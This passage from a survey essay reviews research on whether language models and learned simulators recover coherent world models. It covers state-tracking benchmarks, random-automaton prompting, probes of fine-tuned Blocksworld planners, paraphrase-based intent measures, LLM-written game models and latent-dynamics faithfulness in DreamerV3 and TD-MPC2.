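GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but passed the compression test for only 21% of states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a language model can do well at a logic task without a coherent world model. (They also write that no model scored above 40% on compression, but their table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.)

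The test is strict because five continuations require ten separate chains of reasoning. If disagreements were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4 contradicted itself on about 27% of continuations, which is still a high rate for a puzzle with six possible arrangements. But the test cannot distinguish a model that gets the state wrong from one that gets it right and then makes mistakes when reasoning from it. Complete puzzles may also be easier because the solver has to track only one final arrangement instead of several.

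Nobody appears to have published compression or distinction scores for models released in 2026, so these numbers don't show how current models perform. A related test, *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), gives a model a grid of about 250 cells, explicit rules and a list of events, and asks for the final grid. The most accurate of the six models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. An error rate of about 3% per event would produce the second figure if errors were independent and never cancelled out. The models received the rules in the prompt and had no tools, so the test measures how well they track a state under known rules, not whether they can recover rules.

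### Random automata in the prompt

A tester can get a complete rulebook back by inventing a process and putting examples of it in the prompt. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, did this with random automata that have three states and three symbols. They set two tasks:

- In the completion task, the model sees 30 accepted strings of ten symbols each and has to complete another string so that the automaton accepts it.
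- In the labelling task, the model sees one string in which a 1 follows each symbol if the automaton accepts the string up to that point, and a 0 if it does not. The model has to predict the last label. For strings with an even number of a's, the prompt might begin a0b0c0a1.

Two simple programs provide a comparison. One tries every three-state automaton and keeps those that fit the examples. The other, a 6-gram, looks for earlier places where the last five symbols occurred and predicts what followed them, using fewer symbols if it finds no match. The newest language model was the August 2025 version of GPT-5. In some prompts the researchers also explained the structure, either by describing a three-state automaton or by telling a story about a house with three rooms, portals between them, and red or green walls. The table gives the better result of the two explanations:

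| Method | Completion | Completion, explained | Labelling | Labelling, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three-state automata | 100.0% | – | 96.4% | – |
| 6-gram | 91.7% | – | 93.5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| o3-mini | 81.1% | 69.8% | 74.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 87.5% | 83.6% | 96.7% |

When given no explanation, every language model did worse than the 6-gram. Gupta and colleagues argue that a missing world model cannot be the reason, because a 6-gram has none either. They believe that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language.

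GPT-5's labelling scores suggest a narrower explanation, that it had difficulty choosing which kinds of rule to consider. Given the kind of process to look for, it did as well as the exhaustive search, so it could infer a hidden automaton from 29 labels. Similarly, the language models that had learned Newton's law did not recognise gravitational forces in a list of numbers. This explanation fits the completion task less well, because GPT-5 stayed below the 6-gram there even with the story about the house, and the plain description of an automaton lowered its score to 66.0%. The GPT-5 results also come from only 30 automata.

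### Fine-tuned planners

Planning puzzles make it possible to compare a language model's probabilities with its activations, because their rules are completely known. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters on two such puzzles. In Blocksworld, an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. It can pick up a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, an aeroplane delivers packages. The researchers used equal numbers of three kinds of training plan:

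- Random walks choose valid actions at random, and the final state becomes the goal.
- Random walks without repeats never return to a state they have already visited.
- Optimal plans come from a conventional planning program.

To test the probabilities, the researchers stopped at a random step of a valid plan and listed every possible next action. They scored each action by the average log probability of its tokens. The model passed if every valid action ranked above every invalid one. This avoids setting a threshold, but a single misplaced action fails the whole plan. Blocksworld gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

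| Training plans | Valid plans, 3–5 blocks | Ranking test passed, 3–5 blocks | Valid plans, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 53% |
| Optimal | 100% | 9% | 64% | 59% |

In Logistics, the models passed the ranking test 82%, 33% and 4% of the time.

By contrast, linear probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all three models from the middle layers onwards. The model trained on optimal plans therefore encodes which actions are valid, although its probabilities barely reflect this. As with expert chess games, the loss barely depends on how the model ranks valid actions that the training data leave out. In the walks without repeats, these include any return to an earlier state, which may explain the result in the middle row.

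The probes had less success with the state itself. In the models trained on random walks, they identified perfectly whether the arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on top of which. Emami and colleagues point out that the arm is empty about half the time, which makes this easier to learn than whether one particular block is on another, which is nearly always false.

Neither test predicted which models would handle larger problems. The model with the highest pass rate on the ranking test reached no goals with six blocks, and the validity probe remained accurate for every model. The researchers conclude that training data covering more states leads to better recovery of the rules. The comparison with optimal plans supports this, but models trained on walks without repeats, which were designed to cover more states than plain walks, did much worse on the ranking test than those trained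 on plain walks. Training the models to write out the state after each action did not consistently improve their ranking scores. The researchers did not test whether the models use the information that the probes found.

### Using paraphrases instead of known states

A tester may know that two prompts mean the same thing even when nobody can list the states of the process. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, treat the user's intent as the hidden state. A model should give the same distribution of answers to prompts with the same meaning, and different distributions to prompts with different meanings. These requirements correspond to compression and distinction, with a judgement about meaning in place of the automaton.

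To measure it, they split the variance of a model's numerical answers v into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)],

where I is the intended question and p is the exact prompt. The first part comes from differences between questions, the second from different wordings of the same question, and the third from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt.

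Suppose a tester asks how long it takes to drive 5 km and 10 km across a city, wording each question two ways. The average answers for the two wordings are 10 and 12 minutes for the short trip and 20 and 22 for the long one, and repeated answers to each prompt have a variance of 4. The variance is then 25 from the question, 1 from the wording and 4 from chance, or 83%, 3% and 13% of the total.

Kunievsky and Evans paraphrased prompts by translating them through several languages and back into English. GPT-4.1 filtered out paraphrases whose meaning had changed, and human reviewers checked the method. The question accounted for about 20% of the variance in two small Llama models and about half in three larger Llama and Gemma models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

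The method assumes that the paraphrases mean the same thing, because it counts any reasonable response to a change of meaning as a fault. It also measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that doubled every driving time would get the same three percentages. The percentages depend on the choice of questions too, since comparing trips of 5 km and 50 km would make almost any model look more sensitive to meaning. Because the first two parts use only average answers, the method misses changes of wording that make the answers more spread out without changing their average.

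### World models written by language models

A language model can also write down its model of a situation for people to inspect. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to describe situations as formal games with players, states, actions and transition probabilities. The researchers had written reference versions of nine simple games. Of 135 generated game models, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities add up to one, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly over the first three moves.

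Some of the mismatches may be harmless. The comparison ignores state names but is affected by how finely a model divides states, and two automata with different numbers of states can accept the same language. Comparing legal continuations, as the Myhill-Nerode approach does, would avoid this problem.

Other situations have no single correct version. In one, the host of a dinner in Riyadh asks a robot for mixed seating, and a staff member privately tells it that the venue prefers to separate men and women. Djaffal and colleagues propose that annotators read each description and mark which features a model must include, may include or must not include. This replaces the rulebook with human judgement and assumes that people can agree on what matters. The researchers have not yet carried out this part.

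*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a predicted state of a website or text game by whether an agent would make the same decision in it as in the real state. This test ignores harmless differences in wording, but it assumes that the agent responds to everything that matters. It also requires observations of the real environment, though not its rules.

### Faithful dynamics in learned simulators

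Robots usually receive images rather than a list of positions and velocities. Some learning systems therefore compress what they have seen into a vector z and predict how each action will change it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call such a system faithful if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough observations:

1. f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. The vector that the system predicts after action aₜ equals the one it computes after observing the result.
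2. If two moments have the same vector z, they have the same physical state s.

Latent rollout consistency measures the first condition. The system predicts vectors several steps ahead from the actions alone, and R² compares them with the vectors it computes from the actual observations. The computed vectors replace the missing ground truth, on the assumption that the system encodes its observations well. A system that ignored most of the scene could still score highly, because its vectors would be easy to predict. The researchers therefore also trained probes to read positions and velocities from the vectors. These probes need the true states, which were available only because the experiments used simulators.

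DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM were tested on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a reaching arm. None of the systems solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were already inaccurate a few steps ahead. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and consistency were uncorrelated across tasks.

To find out how TD-MPC2 succeeded, the researchers removed the parts that had learned about rewards and good actions, and planned with its learned dynamics alone. Performance fell sharply for the pendulum and cart models trained on images, whose consistency was close to zero. The removed parts had been compensating for poor dynamics. The systems trained on images were particularly weak on velocity.

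However, a low consistency score does not always mean that the dynamics are wrong. In a control experiment with exact physics and a noisy encoder, small errors in the encoded state grew with each predicted step. Consistency collapsed as a result, even though probe accuracy stayed high and rewards could also stay high. The street maps reconstructed from the taxi models' output are ambiguous in the same way.
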